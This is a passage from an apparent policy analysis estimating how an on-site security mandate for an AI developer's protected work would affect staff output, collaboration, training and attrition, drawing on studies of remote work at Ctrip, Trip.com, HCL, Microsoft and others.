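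Sorting tasks by where they must be done can also divide a team. If a manager gives all the protected tasks to four people and the rest to six, the six can still work from home some days, while the four work the night shifts and may come to resent it. The six also miss discussions inside the facility and may slowly lose track of the project. Shifts cause a similar problem, because people who leave at two don't meet colleagues who arrive at three. Rotating the protected tasks would be fairer, but it gives more people access to the weights, and some of RAND's experts wanted to keep that number in the low tens. A developer that follows that advice will probably have to accept some division and pay the people inside extra for it.

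## Estimating the effect of presence on individual output

Once a developer knows how many home days a mandate would take away, it needs to know whether staff get more done on those days at home or on site. Researchers have measured this at several employers, and their main estimates of the effect of working from home on output, or on output per hour, range from a 13% gain to a 19% loss. The workers, their homes, their tasks and the number of days at home all differed, which helps explain the spread. Almost none of the workers studied did anything like AI research.

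Nearly all of this evidence comes from employers that required or allowed people to work from home. Applying it to an on-site mandate means assuming that a day back on site reverses the effects of a day at home. That seems reasonable for noise and interruptions, but less so for morale, since people may resent losing a benefit more than they enjoyed getting it.

### Two trials at one travel company

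The result most favourable to home working comes from Ctrip, a large Chinese travel agency. *Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2014) describes how the company asked 994 call-centre staff in Shanghai in late 2010 whether they wanted to work from home four days a week. About half did, and 249 of them qualified because they had six months' tenure, broadband and a private room. Those with even-numbered birthdays then worked from home for nine months while the others stayed in the office. Both groups used the same equipment, took calls from the same central queue and earned about half their pay in performance bonuses.

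The home group answered 13% more calls. Most of the gain came from extra minutes on the phone, because people at home started on time, took shorter breaks and called in sick less often. They also got through each call a little faster, which they attributed to the quiet. Quality didn't change. The office group did as well as similar staff at another Ctrip call centre, so disappointment at losing the draw doesn't explain the gap. Over the nine months, 17% of the home group quit, compared with 35% of the office group. Bloom and colleagues warn that the difference in quitting would probably have been smaller if other call centres in Shanghai had also offered home working.

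By 2021 the company was called Trip.com, and it ran another trial on people whose jobs were much more like those at a technology firm. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, followed 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance for six months. Staff with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and everyone else came in all five days. An on-site mandate for hybrid staff would make roughly the opposite change, moving them from partly remote work to fully on-site work.

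Performance reviews showed no difference between the two groups in any of the next four half-years, including in scores for tasks such as innovation and leadership. Promotions looked similar too, though in two of the four periods the data couldn't rule out a gap of two percentage points. Among the 653 engineers, both groups submitted about the same number of lines of code a day.

The finding on code is weaker than it sounds. Bloom and colleagues ruled out an effect larger than 29 lines a day, or 10% of the office group's average, but judging by the test statistic they report, an effect of about 7% in at least one direction would still fit their data. The real margin is probably wider, because the test seems to treat each engineer's daily output as an independent observation, when an engineer who writes a lot of code on Monday will tend to do so on Tuesday too.

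Staff also used less than half of the home days they were offered. Take-up was about 55% among people who had volunteered for the scheme and 40% among the rest, or slightly under one home day a week overall. Someone who actually works at home two days a week would lose about twice as many home days under a mandate as the trial measured.

The trial had a clearer effect on departures. Over the six months, 4.8% of the hybrid group quit, compared with 7.2% of the office group. This estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4.7 percentage points. The difference was largest among women, 4.2% of whom quit in the hybrid group and 9.2% in the office group, and it was also large among people with long commutes. About 3% of managers quit in both groups. Trip.com estimated that each departure cost about $20,000 in recruitment and training, and it extended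 hybrid work to the whole company. James Liang, an author of both papers, co-founded Trip.com, though assigning people to groups by birthday left little room to bias the result.

Hybrid staff also shifted some of their hours from home days to other days. IBJ, a business news outlet that covered an earlier draft, reported that they worked about 80 minutes less on home days and about 30 minutes more on other workdays and at the weekend. Staff whose work has to stay inside a secure site could make up the time only by staying late or coming in at the weekend.

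### Where people got less done at home

For *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (2023), Atkin, Schoar and Shinde set up a data-entry business in Chennai, India, and randomly assigned its 235 recruits to work at home or in the office. All the recruits used identical laptops and had a target of 35 hours a week for eight weeks. Those at home typed 18% fewer correct entries a minute than those in the office, and 30% fewer on the harder tasks. About two-thirds of the gap was present on the first day, and the rest developed because the office workers learned faster.

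The call-centre trial and the data-entry trial both measured routine solo work, yet they got opposite results. Home conditions are a likely reason. Ctrip accepted only people with a private room, while Atkin and colleagues describe typical homes in Indian cities as cramped and noisy. Ctrip's staff had also spent at least six months learning the job in the office and had all asked to work from home, whereas many of the Chennai recruits had never had an office job.

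*Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) reports an experiment that offered short data-entry jobs to 1,670 households in West Bengal. Here too, interruptions broke concentration, so women got less done at home. But 48% took a job they could do at home around childcare, compared with 15% for an office job. An employer there that insisted on the office would have got more work from each person but had far fewer people to choose from.

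*Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) is the better warning for AI developers, whose researchers are well paid and presumably have somewhere quiet to work. The researchers studied 10,384 IT professionals at HCL Technologies, an Indian company that sent all its employees home in March 2020. Employees did not choose the move, and there was no control group, so the study compared the same people before and after it. They estimate that output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. Meetings and coordination took up more of the day, leaving less uninterrupted time. Output per hour fell more for employees with children at home, but it also fell for those without children.

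HCL scored each employee's monthly output against a target, and the average score barely changed, going from 100.8 to 100.3, but recorded working time rose from 5.1 to 7.0 hours a day. Both measures have problems. In at least half of the monthly records the employee hit the target exactly, so the score could show little change in either direction. The monitoring software recorded activity on work devices and meetings in the calendar, so it presumably missed a chat at a colleague's desk but recorded the video call that replaced it, which would make hours at home look longer than they were.

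Which of these figures to use depends on whether the loss falls on the developer or its staff. A developer pays its staff a salary, so it loses nothing if they work longer hours, at the expense of their free time, to produce the same amount in a month. By that measure, ending home days at HCL would have given the company hardly any extra output.

### How selection can look like an effect of location

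Comparing a company's remote workers with its office workers can show a difference in output even if location has no effect on it. Suppose a developer has 100 engineers. The 65 fast ones finish 12 tasks a month and the 35 slower ones finish 8, wherever they work. The slower engineers are more likely to take remote jobs, perhaps because the fast ones want to be near whoever decides promotions.

| Where they work | Fast engineers | Slower engineers | Tasks a month | Tasks per engineer |
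|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 5 | 15 | 180 | 9.0 |
| Office | 60 | 20 | 880 | 11.0 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 1,060 | 10.6 |

The remote engineers look 18% less productive. If the developer ordered all 20 of them into the office, they would still finish 180 tasks a month and the total would still be 1,060. The whole gap is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who takes which job. The treatment effect, which is the change that location causes in the same person, is zero. In general:

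observed gap = selection effect + treatment effect

*Working Remotely?* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2024) separates the effect of remote work from differences in who takes remote jobs. It studies the call centres of a large US retailer that had hired some people for remote jobs and others for office jobs. Before the pandemic, the remote staff answered 12% fewer calls an hour than the office staff. When the offices closed and everyone worked from home, the gap narrowed by 4 percentage points, which is the paper's estimate of the effect of working remotely. The remaining 8 points must reflect who had taken the remote jobs, since everyone was now at home.

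This split is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. An earlier draft, Emanuel and Harrington's *“Working” Remotely?* (2021), put the treatment effect at a gain of 7% to 8%, with selection strong enough to hide it. Emanuel and Harrington left the 2018 data out of *Working Remotely or Remotely Working?* (2023) because the records of workers' schedules start only in 2019, and dropping that data may be why the sign changed. In the 2023 paper, they also found that junior staff with simple calls did better at home, while senior staff with complicated calls did worse.

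Selection can also run the other way. In Chennai, applicants who preferred to work from home were 12% faster in a typing test before they started. But they were 27% less productive at home than in the office, compared with 13% for people who preferred the office. Atkin and colleagues attribute part of this difference to family duties, which can make people want to be at home and also distract them there. However, only 11% of those who preferred home had family care responsibilities, and much of the difference remains unexplained.

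Those preferences were strong. In the early rounds of hiring, Atkin and colleagues assigned 50 people who had asked to work from home to the office, and 40 of them quit as soon as they heard. A bonus of about a week's pay for finishing the first week, and stricter screening of applicants, brought drop-out in this group down to 18%, about the same as among people who wanted to work in the office and were assigned there. These were new recruits to a job that lasted 12 weeks at most, so the figures are weak evidence of how many AI researchers would leave.

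Ctrip employees chose better once they had tried working from home. When the trial ended, the company let everyone choose again. About half of the home group returned to the office, many because they were lonely, and those who had done badly at home were the most likely to return. Among the people who then worked from home, the gain in output rose to 22%. Hybrid staff at an AI developer have mostly had years to find out which days and tasks suit them at home. A mandate would override those choices, so it could reduce output somewhat more than a randomised trial would suggest. Home workers at Ctrip also won fewer promotions than office colleagues with similar results. According to Emanuel and Harrington's 2023 draft, the resulting stigma reduced take-up so much that Ctrip later dropped the programme.

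In *Work-From-Anywhere*, Choudhury, Foroughi and Larson (2021) studied US patent examiners who already worked from home and were then allowed to live wherever they liked. The examiners' output rose by 4.4%, with no increase in work that had to be redone. All of them had asked for the change, but a monthly quota agreed with their union determined when each could move, so the timing had little to do with their performance. They worked mostly alone and had first spent at least two years in the office. Choudhury and colleagues think the examiners worked harder because they valued the freedom. The study's main estimate doesn't compare home with the office, so it doesn't show how losing two home days would affect output. It is more relevant to remote researchers who would have to move to keep their jobs, and who might put in less effort if they resented it.

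The popularity of remote work isn't good evidence that it raises output either. *Why Remote Work Stuck* (Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova, 2025) uses a model of the US labour market to explain why remote work was still 9.1 percentage points more common in 2024 than in 2019. It attributes 60% of the rise to workers valuing flexibility more and 30% to better technology. Employers may therefore be offering home days mainly to attract staff, which could be worthwhile even if it slightly reduces output.

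### A range for two lost home days

Most of these studies compare working in the office with working at home for all or nearly all of the week. A hybrid worker who has to come in full-time usually loses two days at home. The table below scales each result in proportion, so two days at home have half the effect of four. In the last column, a plus sign means output rises when the worker moves on site.

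| Study | Home days a week | Effect of home working on output | Implied effect of ending two home days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, Ctrip | 4 | +13% | −6% |
| Bloom and colleagues, Trip.com | About 1 | None found | None, with a wide margin |
| Atkin and colleagues | Nearly 5 | −18% | +8% |
| Gibbs and colleagues, output per month | 5 | −0.5% | About 0 |
| Gibbs and colleagues, output per hour | 5 | −8% to −19% | +3% to +8% |
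| Emanuel and Harrington | 5 | −4% | +2% |

Proportional scaling probably exaggerates the effect in both directions, because someone with two home days can save reading and solo coding for them and hold meetings on the other three, while someone who is always at home has to do everything there. The largest effects in the table also come from phone calls and from data entry in crowded flats, which differ greatly from work at an AI developer.

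A defensible range for the change in a hybrid worker's own output is −5% to +5%, centred on zero, though this is a judgement and not a confidence interval. The centre is zero mainly because of the Trip.com trial, the only one of these studies that randomly varied hybrid work among graduate professionals. It found little difference in reviews, promotions or code. The trial alone doesn't justify the width of the range, which also relies on the other studies and on the argument that scaling up overstates their results. Without that argument, an effect of 7% from slightly less than one home day would scale to about 15% for two, well outside the range.

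Commuting time gives a rough check. The average commute at Ctrip was 80 minutes a day, so two extra days of commuting a week would take 2 hours 40 minutes. Gibbs and colleagues cite a survey in which people said they worked for about 35% of the commuting time they saved. If AI staff do the same, each would work nearly an hour less a week under the mandate, or about 2% of a 50-hour week. That is well inside the range, though Gibbs and colleagues found that commuting time didn't predict who worked longer hours at HCL.

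For the hypothetical developer with 1,000 covered staff, the estimated effect on the 500 hybrid staff ranges from losing 25 people's work to gaining 25 people's work. The 400 who already come in every day do not affect this range. The 100 fully remote staff need a separate, much wider estimate. Taken at face value, the Ctrip and Chennai results suggest that moving a fully remote worker to the office could lower output by as much as 12% or raise it by as much as 22%.

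The range covers only the effect of working on site instead of remotely, because everyone on site in these studies worked in an ordinary office rather than a secure facility. The range also leaves out feedback, mentoring and invention, where one person's presence affects what colleagues produce.

### How far this carries over to AI research

The range seems usable for staff who write and maintain software. It is much less certain for researchers, because nobody has a good unit for their output, as a call centre has with calls. A researcher might spend three weeks finding out that an idea doesn't work, or change five lines of code and save a month of computing, and a count of lines would miss the value of both. Lines of code are also a worse measure now than they were at Trip.com in 2021, since AI agents may have written much of the code that an engineer submits.

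A few findings hint that harder work suffers more at home. The Chennai recruits fell furthest behind on the difficult tasks, and the retailer's senior staff lost output while its junior staff gained. Gibbs and colleagues also mention a study of professional chess players, who played worse online during the pandemic than in face-to-face tournaments. But the difficult tasks in Chennai involved reading handwriting and typing special characters, and playing in a chess tournament is very different from working in an open-plan office. Research also needs long stretches of concentration, which some people find only at home.

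The older estimates may also be going out of date. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) looks at US companies that did more remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 because of competition for staff. For every 10 percentage points of extra remote hiring, the share of their job adverts that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024 rose by 0.4 points. The effect was much stronger at companies with return-to-office mandates, and Schubert takes these mandates as a sign that remote work was going badly. A mandate may only reflect what executives believe, and Schubert doesn't measure output. Still, if companies are using AI to get around the difficulties of working apart, a study from 2020 will overstate how much they would gain by bringing people back.

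A range of −10% to +10%, centred on zero, seems sensible for researchers, since the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. A developer could try to narrow this range with its own trial before imposing a mandate, for example by asking half of its hybrid staff, chosen by birthday, to come in every day for six months. Asking people how productive they feel would be unreliable. At Trip.com, managers initially expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6% but later thought it raised productivity by 1.0%, and opinions improved about as much among staff who had stayed in the office as among those who had worked from home.

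If the two groups of engineers at Trip.com wrote about the same amount of code, a trial with a measure as noisy as Trip.com's would need more than 2,500 engineers to have a good chance of detecting a 5% effect. Comparing each person with their own earlier output would reduce that number, but a developer with 1,000 covered staff would probably still learn only whether the effect was very large. The developer might do better to measure something narrower that it cares about, such as the time between a training run failing and someone restarting it.

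## Estimating the effect of presence on collaboration, training and new ideas

Measures of individual output miss what people do for their colleagues. An engineer who spends an hour explaining a bug to a new hire looks less productive that day, and the benefit shows up months later in the new hire's work. People often cite gains like this as a reason to bring workers back to the office, and decent evidence supports some of them.

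Hybrid staff already get part of the gain on their office days. Two teammates who each choose three office days a week at random will overlap on 1.8 days on average. Their manager could raise that to three by assigning them the same days, which wouldn't require the developer to build anything. A five-day on-site mandate would raise it to five.

### Feedback between engineers

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American online retailer in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026). Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one headquarters building and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team was split often depended on whether there was a free desk nearby when someone joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone was equally far apart, so any difference that seating had caused should have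 disappeared.

The researchers counted the comments that engineers received when colleagues reviewed their code, a required step before the code goes live. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 23.9% more comments per program (a single reviewed change to the code) than those on two-building teams. After the offices closed, engineers on one-building teams lost about 1.5 comments per program, or 18.3%, relative to engineers on two-building teams. This is the paper's main estimate of the effect of sitting together. The change came entirely from teammates' comments. There was no such gap in comments from other teams, whose distance had changed similarly for both groups.

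The comments were written in an online tool, so they could have continued from home. Emanuel and colleagues think people ask questions more freely when they see each other every day. Engineers who sat with their team asked 48% more follow-up questions, and a disproportionate share of the comments that disappeared were useful ones.

New and younger engineers gained most from sitting together, and women gained more than men. But sitting together reduced experienced engineers' output. Those on one-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than their counterparts on two-building teams, at a company where two a month in the main code-base was typical. When Emanuel and colleagues presented the results at the retailer, one senior engineer said she had felt more productive at home but had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

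A team at a secure site should get the same gain in feedback if everyone is inside and the review tool runs on the internal network. But a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as being several states away. Having even one teammate in another building reduced feedback between people who still sat together by 14.5%, probably because the team then moved its daily meeting to video to include that person.

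This is awkward for a developer that sorts work by the hour, because teammates at home that day can't join a call about protected work. The team has to leave them out or save the discussion for a day when everyone is on site.

### Contact between teams

Offices also bring people into contact with colleagues they don't work with directly. Yang, Holtz and colleagues measured this at Microsoft in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*. Holtz (2021) describes the data as the emails, calendars, messages and calls of more than 61,000 US staff in the first half of 2020. Some of them had already worked from home before the pandemic. The researchers treated any change in that group's behaviour as an effect of the pandemic itself and subtracted it from the change among staff who had just switched to remote work.

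Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that people spent with other business groups by about a quarter. Time with weak ties, or colleagues they were only loosely connected to, fell by 32%, according to *The Future of Information Work*, an article by members of the same team. People also added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. *The effect of co-location on human communication networks* (2022) reports a similar pattern in email at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where much of the network persisted when people were off campus but fewer weak ties formed.

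The Microsoft study did not measure whether the company's work got worse. Yang and colleagues say that this would need longer studies, and that their results cover full-time remote work rather than hybrid weeks. But they found that many of the effects depended as much on where a person's colleagues worked as on where that person worked, which matters when deciding how many people a mandate should cover. Thirty people in a secure room would see each other, but the researchers they used to run into might still be at home or on another floor.

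Locked rooms can further reduce contact between teams. In an open office, someone who prepares training data may sit near the people who test finished models and hear about a problem before anyone writes it up. If each team has its own secure room and access list, the two groups can hardly meet even when both are on site five days a week. OpenAI has separated staff in a similar way without requiring everyone to work inside a SCIF. SiliconANGLE (2025) described this "tenting" system, in which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. Locked rooms would reduce contact less at a developer that already does this.

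The alternative is a strict outer boundary with free movement inside it. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, worked roughly this way. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, it had fences, guards and colour-coded badges, but its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, didn't regulate conversation inside the technical area. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider bomb project, complained that people were discussing too much of the project, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists to the colloquium but not technicians.

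Two of the scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spying for the Soviet Union, so free conversation inside a secure facility can expose secrets to spies. A developer could limit the damage by letting staff talk freely but giving far fewer of them access to the model weights.

### New ideas

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, two business-school researchers, tested whether people have fewer ideas over video. They ran a laboratory experiment and a larger one at a company (Andrews, *Thinking Inside the Box*, 2022). In the laboratory, 602 volunteers (CORDIS) worked in pairs. Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a Frisbee or bubble wrap, then a minute to choose their best one (Axios, *The cost of Zoom*, 2022). Pairs in the same room produced 15% to 20% more ideas than pairs on video.

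The company experiment involved 1,490 engineers in five countries, who suggested ideas that might become real products. Those who met in person had about 15% more ideas than those who met by video, and judges rated their ideas as more original. Meeting by video did not make the engineers worse at choosing between ideas. The researchers excluded a group in Poland that met in a hotel conference room and was distracted by the refreshments (Medical Xpress, 2022).

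This is good evidence about short brainstorming sessions but weak support for a mandate, because a hybrid team can brainstorm on days when everyone is in. Brucks also suggests turning the camera off while generating ideas. She explains the gap by saying that people on video keep their eyes on the screen, and that this narrower visual focus narrows their thinking. The laboratory offices contained a bowl of lemons and a poster of a skeleton, and people who remembered more of the room tended to be more creative. Two researchers in a secure room should do better than two on a video call, but if her explanation is right, a windowless room with bare walls may lose some of the benefit, though nobody seems to have tested this.

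Having ideas is also different from getting them into products. Song, Liu and Agarwal (2026), in *Remote Work*, followed iPhone apps from May 2020 to June 2023 and dated each company's move to remote work from its first advert for a remote development job. After the move, the company's apps had 10.0% more major releases and 11.1% more new features, compared with apps from companies that hadn't yet gone remote. The share of features copied from competitors didn't rise. The gain was larger for teams with experience of open-source projects, where people are used to dividing work into separate modules.

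One remote job advert is weak evidence of how a whole team works, though Song and colleagues got similar results when they required a larger share of remote adverts. They also found that teams grew and gained skills after adopting remote work, which suggests that some of the improvement came from hiring people who lived elsewhere. An AI developer that required on-site work would lose that advantage even if its existing staff worked better together.

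### Colleagues at other sites

For collaboration between cities, the largest study is by Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, who analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patents. They scored each one by how later work cited it:

disruption = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

Here *i* is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. A positive score means that later researchers mostly treated the paper as a new starting point. If *i* is 6, *j* is 2 and *k* is 2, the score is 0.4.

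Single-city teams had a positive score on 28% of their papers, compared with 22% for teams whose members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart. Much of that gap reflects differences between the teams. When Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size, the individual author and other factors, the rates for papers were 20.4% for single-city teams and 19.5% for multi-city teams. For patents, they were 58.2% and 56.5%. A developer that used the raw gap would therefore overstate the harm from distance several times over.

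According to contribution statements in four journals, the same scientist helped to conceive the research in 63% of single-city papers but only 51% of multi-city ones. Two co-authors in the same city had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however much they differed in status, as measured by citations. For co-authors in different cities, the chance fell from 33% when they had equal citations to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many as the other.

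Lin and colleagues counted a team as on site if its members' institutions were in the same city, even if a co-author worked from home. These results therefore don't compare working from home with working in the office. The study is more relevant to a developer with researchers in both London and San Francisco, but an on-site mandate would still leave those two groups in separate cities.

In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million preprints (papers posted online before journal publication). After the pandemic began, co-authors were further apart and papers on subjects other than COVID-19 received fewer citations in their first year. Venturini and colleagues suggest that losing face-to-face contact reduced the quality of research. But these are two trends over the same period, with no comparison group.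 Lin and colleagues also found that citations normally rise with the distance between co-authors, so this study shouldn't change an estimate of the effect of presence much.

A mandate can also make distant colleagues harder to reach. If protected work is allowed only on an isolated network in California, a researcher in London can't open the same file or talk about it on an ordinary call. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows linked secure sites, which would help, but both sites need a secure room and an approved connection.

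The bomb project had this problem too. David Hawkins wrote in a 1946 official history, quoted in Los Alamos Science (1983), that even the early work suffered from the lack of "an organization united in one locality". Bringing people to Los Alamos dealt with that, but Groves still forbade discussion there of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, information the Department of Energy calls vital to the laboratory. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

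### One secure site or two

The online retailer's later data allow a rough comparison between teams kept together and teams that were split. In 2023 the company told engineers to come in three days a week. After that, headquarters engineers whose whole team was based there wrote 0.91 fewer programs a month (11.7%) than those with at least one teammate elsewhere. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months, and 1.4 points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that the team immediately undid the change.

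The table applies those differences to a team of ten, under the assumptions that the split team has the retailer's average rates of deleted files (15% of programs) and undone changes (3.5%), that no program has both, and that a program with a deleted file is a complete loss. The comment figures come from the earlier comparison between one building and two.

| Per month | Whole team at one site | Team split between two sites |
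|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 69 | 78 |
| Programs with files later deleted | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Programs undone because of a bug | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Programs that last | 58.8 | 63.6 |
| Review comments per program | 9.5 | 8.0 |

The split team produces about 8% more lasting programs because its experienced engineers spend more time on their own code, but the united team has 1.3 fewer emergencies a month. If each emergency loses as much work as about four programs take, the two teams are equally productive overall. At an AI developer, a bug that ruins a week of training could easily lose more work than that.

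These numbers are uncertain. Even under the three-day rule, an engineer on a united team was near only 27% of teammates on an average day, compared with 13% on a split team. That is a small difference to explain a 12% drop in programs. Either the occasional day with everyone present matters a great deal, or the estimate is too high.

The comparison also makes a split between secure sites look better than it would be. The retailer's engineers could all see the same code and call each other at any time. Two secure sites with a good link would be similar. Without a link, each engineer on a team split five and five has four teammates available to review code instead of nine, and someone has to carry files between the sites. It would be surprising if the split team still did better. A developer with two sites should therefore try to keep each team within one of them, even if some people have to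 change teams.

### Effects that take years

The retailer's data also provide some evidence that the training lasts. While everyone was at home, engineers who had previously sat with their team were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce serious bugs than similar engineers who hadn't. The more months they had spent on such a team, the better their code was. But they were also more attractive to competitors. During the closures, 1.2% of them left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of engineers from two-building teams, and by the end almost a quarter had gone. AI developers hire from each other, so some of the benefit of training junior staff well may go to a developer's rivals.

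The effects of poor onboarding can also take a year or more to appear. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (Šmite, Zieris and Damm, 2025) analysed staff records from 2016 to 2025 at the telecommunications company Ericsson in Sweden. People who joined between January 2020 and August 2021, when new staff mostly started from home, were less likely than earlier recruits to resign in their first six months. Between six months and three years, their risk of resigning was 80% higher, even though the offices had reopened. After three years there was no clear difference.

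The evidence is weaker because Ericsson had no comparable group that started in the office at the same time. Vacancies in the Swedish technology sector peaked from late 2021 to autumn 2022, when many of these recruits had enough experience to change jobs. Šmite and colleagues reply that resignations settled down before vacancies declined, which supports their argument but doesn't prove it.

People who joined Ericsson after September 2021, under hybrid work, resigned at about the same rate as those who had joined when everyone was on site. From 2022, Ericsson asked employees to be in the office half the time, and didn't strictly enforce even that. Full-time presence therefore seems unnecessary for this retention benefit. A secure site could even recreate the original problem, since a recruit waiting three months for vetting can't enter the room where the team works. Such recruits would need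 unprotected tasks and a mentor who works outside with them on some days.

No study seems to have followed junior staff for several years to compare working on site three days a week with five. The Trip.com trial comes closest, but it tracked promotions for only two years, and its hybrid staff worked from home less than one day a week. The retailer's data on feedback also end in 2020, and AI agents may now answer many of the questions a new engineer would have asked a colleague. For a hybrid team whose members already come in on the same days, a reasonable first-year estimate of the gain from extra collaboration is about zero. Over several years, a small gain from training is plausible if experienced staff work in the same room as junior staff and stay with the company.

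## Estimating how many staff a mandate drives out

Experienced staff can train junior colleagues only if they stay, and two large studies suggest that return-to-office mandates drive some of them away. Both use online career profiles to identify who left after a mandate. One found that departures rose by about 14% across 54 firms. The other found that the workforce at three technology companies became more junior, but the study can't establish whether more people left overall.

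### Three mandates in 2022

Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024), in *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, studied Apple, Microsoft and SpaceX because none of them had layoffs in the two quarters before its mandate or the quarter after. Apple asked staff to spend one day a week in the office, Microsoft asked for half the week, and SpaceX demanded 40 hours. The results below come from the version that a journal accepted in September 2026.

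Comparing Microsoft before and after its April 2022 mandate would be misleading. In June, 63% of its new hires were entry-level, compared with 3% in other months, so its staff would have become more junior anyway. Van Dijcke and colleagues therefore estimated what Microsoft would have looked like without the mandate:

1. They took job titles and start and end dates from 49,083 Microsoft profiles, and did the same for 31 firms that had no mandate at the time.
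2. For each firm and quarter, they ranked staff from the shortest time at the company to the longest, which shows the whole distribution of tenure instead of just the average.
3. They gave each of the 31 firms a weight so that the mixture matched Microsoft's distribution in the two quarters before the mandate. Amazon got the largest weight, 19%, followed by Autodesk and Dell.
4. They used the same weights to build a "synthetic Microsoft" for the quarter after the mandate. The gap between this and the real Microsoft is the estimated effect.
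5. They repeated the exercise for each of the 31 firms as if it had imposed the mandate, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance.

Suppose the mixture contained only two firms, weighted 70% and 30%. If the employee three-quarters of the way up each firm's ranking has been there for 4 years at the first firm and 6 years at the second, the synthetic figure is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 years. If Microsoft's actual figure is 4.45 years, the estimated effect is a loss of about 55 days.

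Among Microsoft's longest-serving staff, tenure fell by about two months. When Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2025), in *disco*, repeated the analysis on slightly altered data, they found a drop of 55 days in the top quarter of the ranking, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 102 days. There was no clear change among newer staff. Job titles also became more junior at all three companies:

| Company | Required attendance | Shift towards junior titles, in percentage points | Chance of a shift this large without an effect | Share of US staff with a profile in the data |
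|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | One day a week | About 2 | 7% | 29% |
| Microsoft | Half the week | About 2 | 3% | 42% |
| SpaceX | Full-time | About 5 | 5% | 24% |

News articles often give larger numbers. Thier (2024), in *Some of the most talented, high-ranking workers at Apple, Microsoft, and SpaceX*, reported that the share of senior staff fell by 4% at Apple, 5% at Microsoft and 15% at SpaceX. These figures came from an early draft, and the accepted estimates are about a third to a half as large.

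### Who left Microsoft, and where they went

Departures, hiring and promotions all change the mix of titles, so a five-point shift towards junior titles doesn't mean that 5% of staff quit. The researchers separated departures from the other two only for Microsoft.

There, 1.55% of staff left each month before the mandate and 1.59% afterwards. Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that the mandate changed who left but not how many. Their evidence that the number didn't change is weak, because their test could rule out only changes larger than about 1.5 percentage points a month, which is roughly the departure rate itself. A 14% rise would be about 0.2 points, far too small to detect.

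The evidence on who left is better. Leavers had been at Microsoft 111 days longer on average than the synthetic comparison predicted, and the share with senior titles was 8.4 percentage points higher, though the second result is less certain. But about 50 in every 1,000 staff left in a quarter, so 8.4 points means only four more senior leavers and four fewer junior ones per 1,000 staff. The total shift in titles was about 17 per 1,000, so departures seem to explain only about a quarter of it. The rest could come from hiring, promotions or error. Microsoft's June hires were also more junior than those in the synthetic comparison, 46% of whom were entry-level, although Van Dijcke and colleagues consider that gap small enough to be chance.

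More of the long-serving leavers went to large companies such as Meta, Snap, Intel and Boeing. Of all leavers, a smaller share than expected went to start-ups. The study found no sign that leavers were more likely to become unemployed or take a lower title, but it had no pay data, so some leavers may have accepted less money. A similar pattern at an AI developer would be a security problem as well as a staffing one, since a researcher who moves to a rival takes knowledge of research secrets with them.

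### Departures at 54 firms

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain*, give a better estimate of how many people leave. They used LinkedIn profiles to track more than three million workers at 54 large American technology and finance firms that announced mandates between 2020 and 2023. They compared the change in departures at these firms with the wider trend, and found no effect when they repeated the test with made-up mandate dates.

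Departures rose by 13% to 14% after return-to-office mandates, so a firm that would have lost 100 people in a year lost about 113 or 114. The rise was nearly three times as large among women as among men, and larger among managers and people who listed more skills. According to *RTO Mandates Catalyze Brain Drain in Top Firms*, a summary by the consultancy Disaster Avoidance Experts, most of the mandates were hybrid, so the effect of a full-time rule could well be larger.

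Hiring also got harder. The average vacancy stayed open for 63 days instead of 51, and the hiring rate fell by 17%. The share of leavers who moved to a job at the same level or lower rose from 41.6% to 46.4%. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people gave up advancement for flexibility.

The two studies' findings on women differ. Van Dijcke and colleagues found no difference between men and women at Microsoft, but they could easily have missed one because the comparison included only about 1,800 leavers across all its firms.

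### Microsoft's objection and other doubts

Amy Coleman, Microsoft's head of human resources, told Fortune that the company's internal data didn't match the findings, Thier reports. She also objected to the term "return to office mandate" because Microsoft considered itself a hybrid workplace. An Apple spokesman said the study drew "inaccurate conclusions" and that attrition was at "historically low levels", according to IBJ.

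Microsoft's own records should be more accurate than profiles covering 42% of its US staff, but it doesn't seem to have published them. Apple's reply also doesn't address the main finding, because attrition can be low even when more of the people who leave are senior. Coleman has a point about the word "mandate", since the press reported that attendance stayed below the 50% target for the first few months. A developer that blocks remote access to protected systems couldn't be as lenient about attendance.

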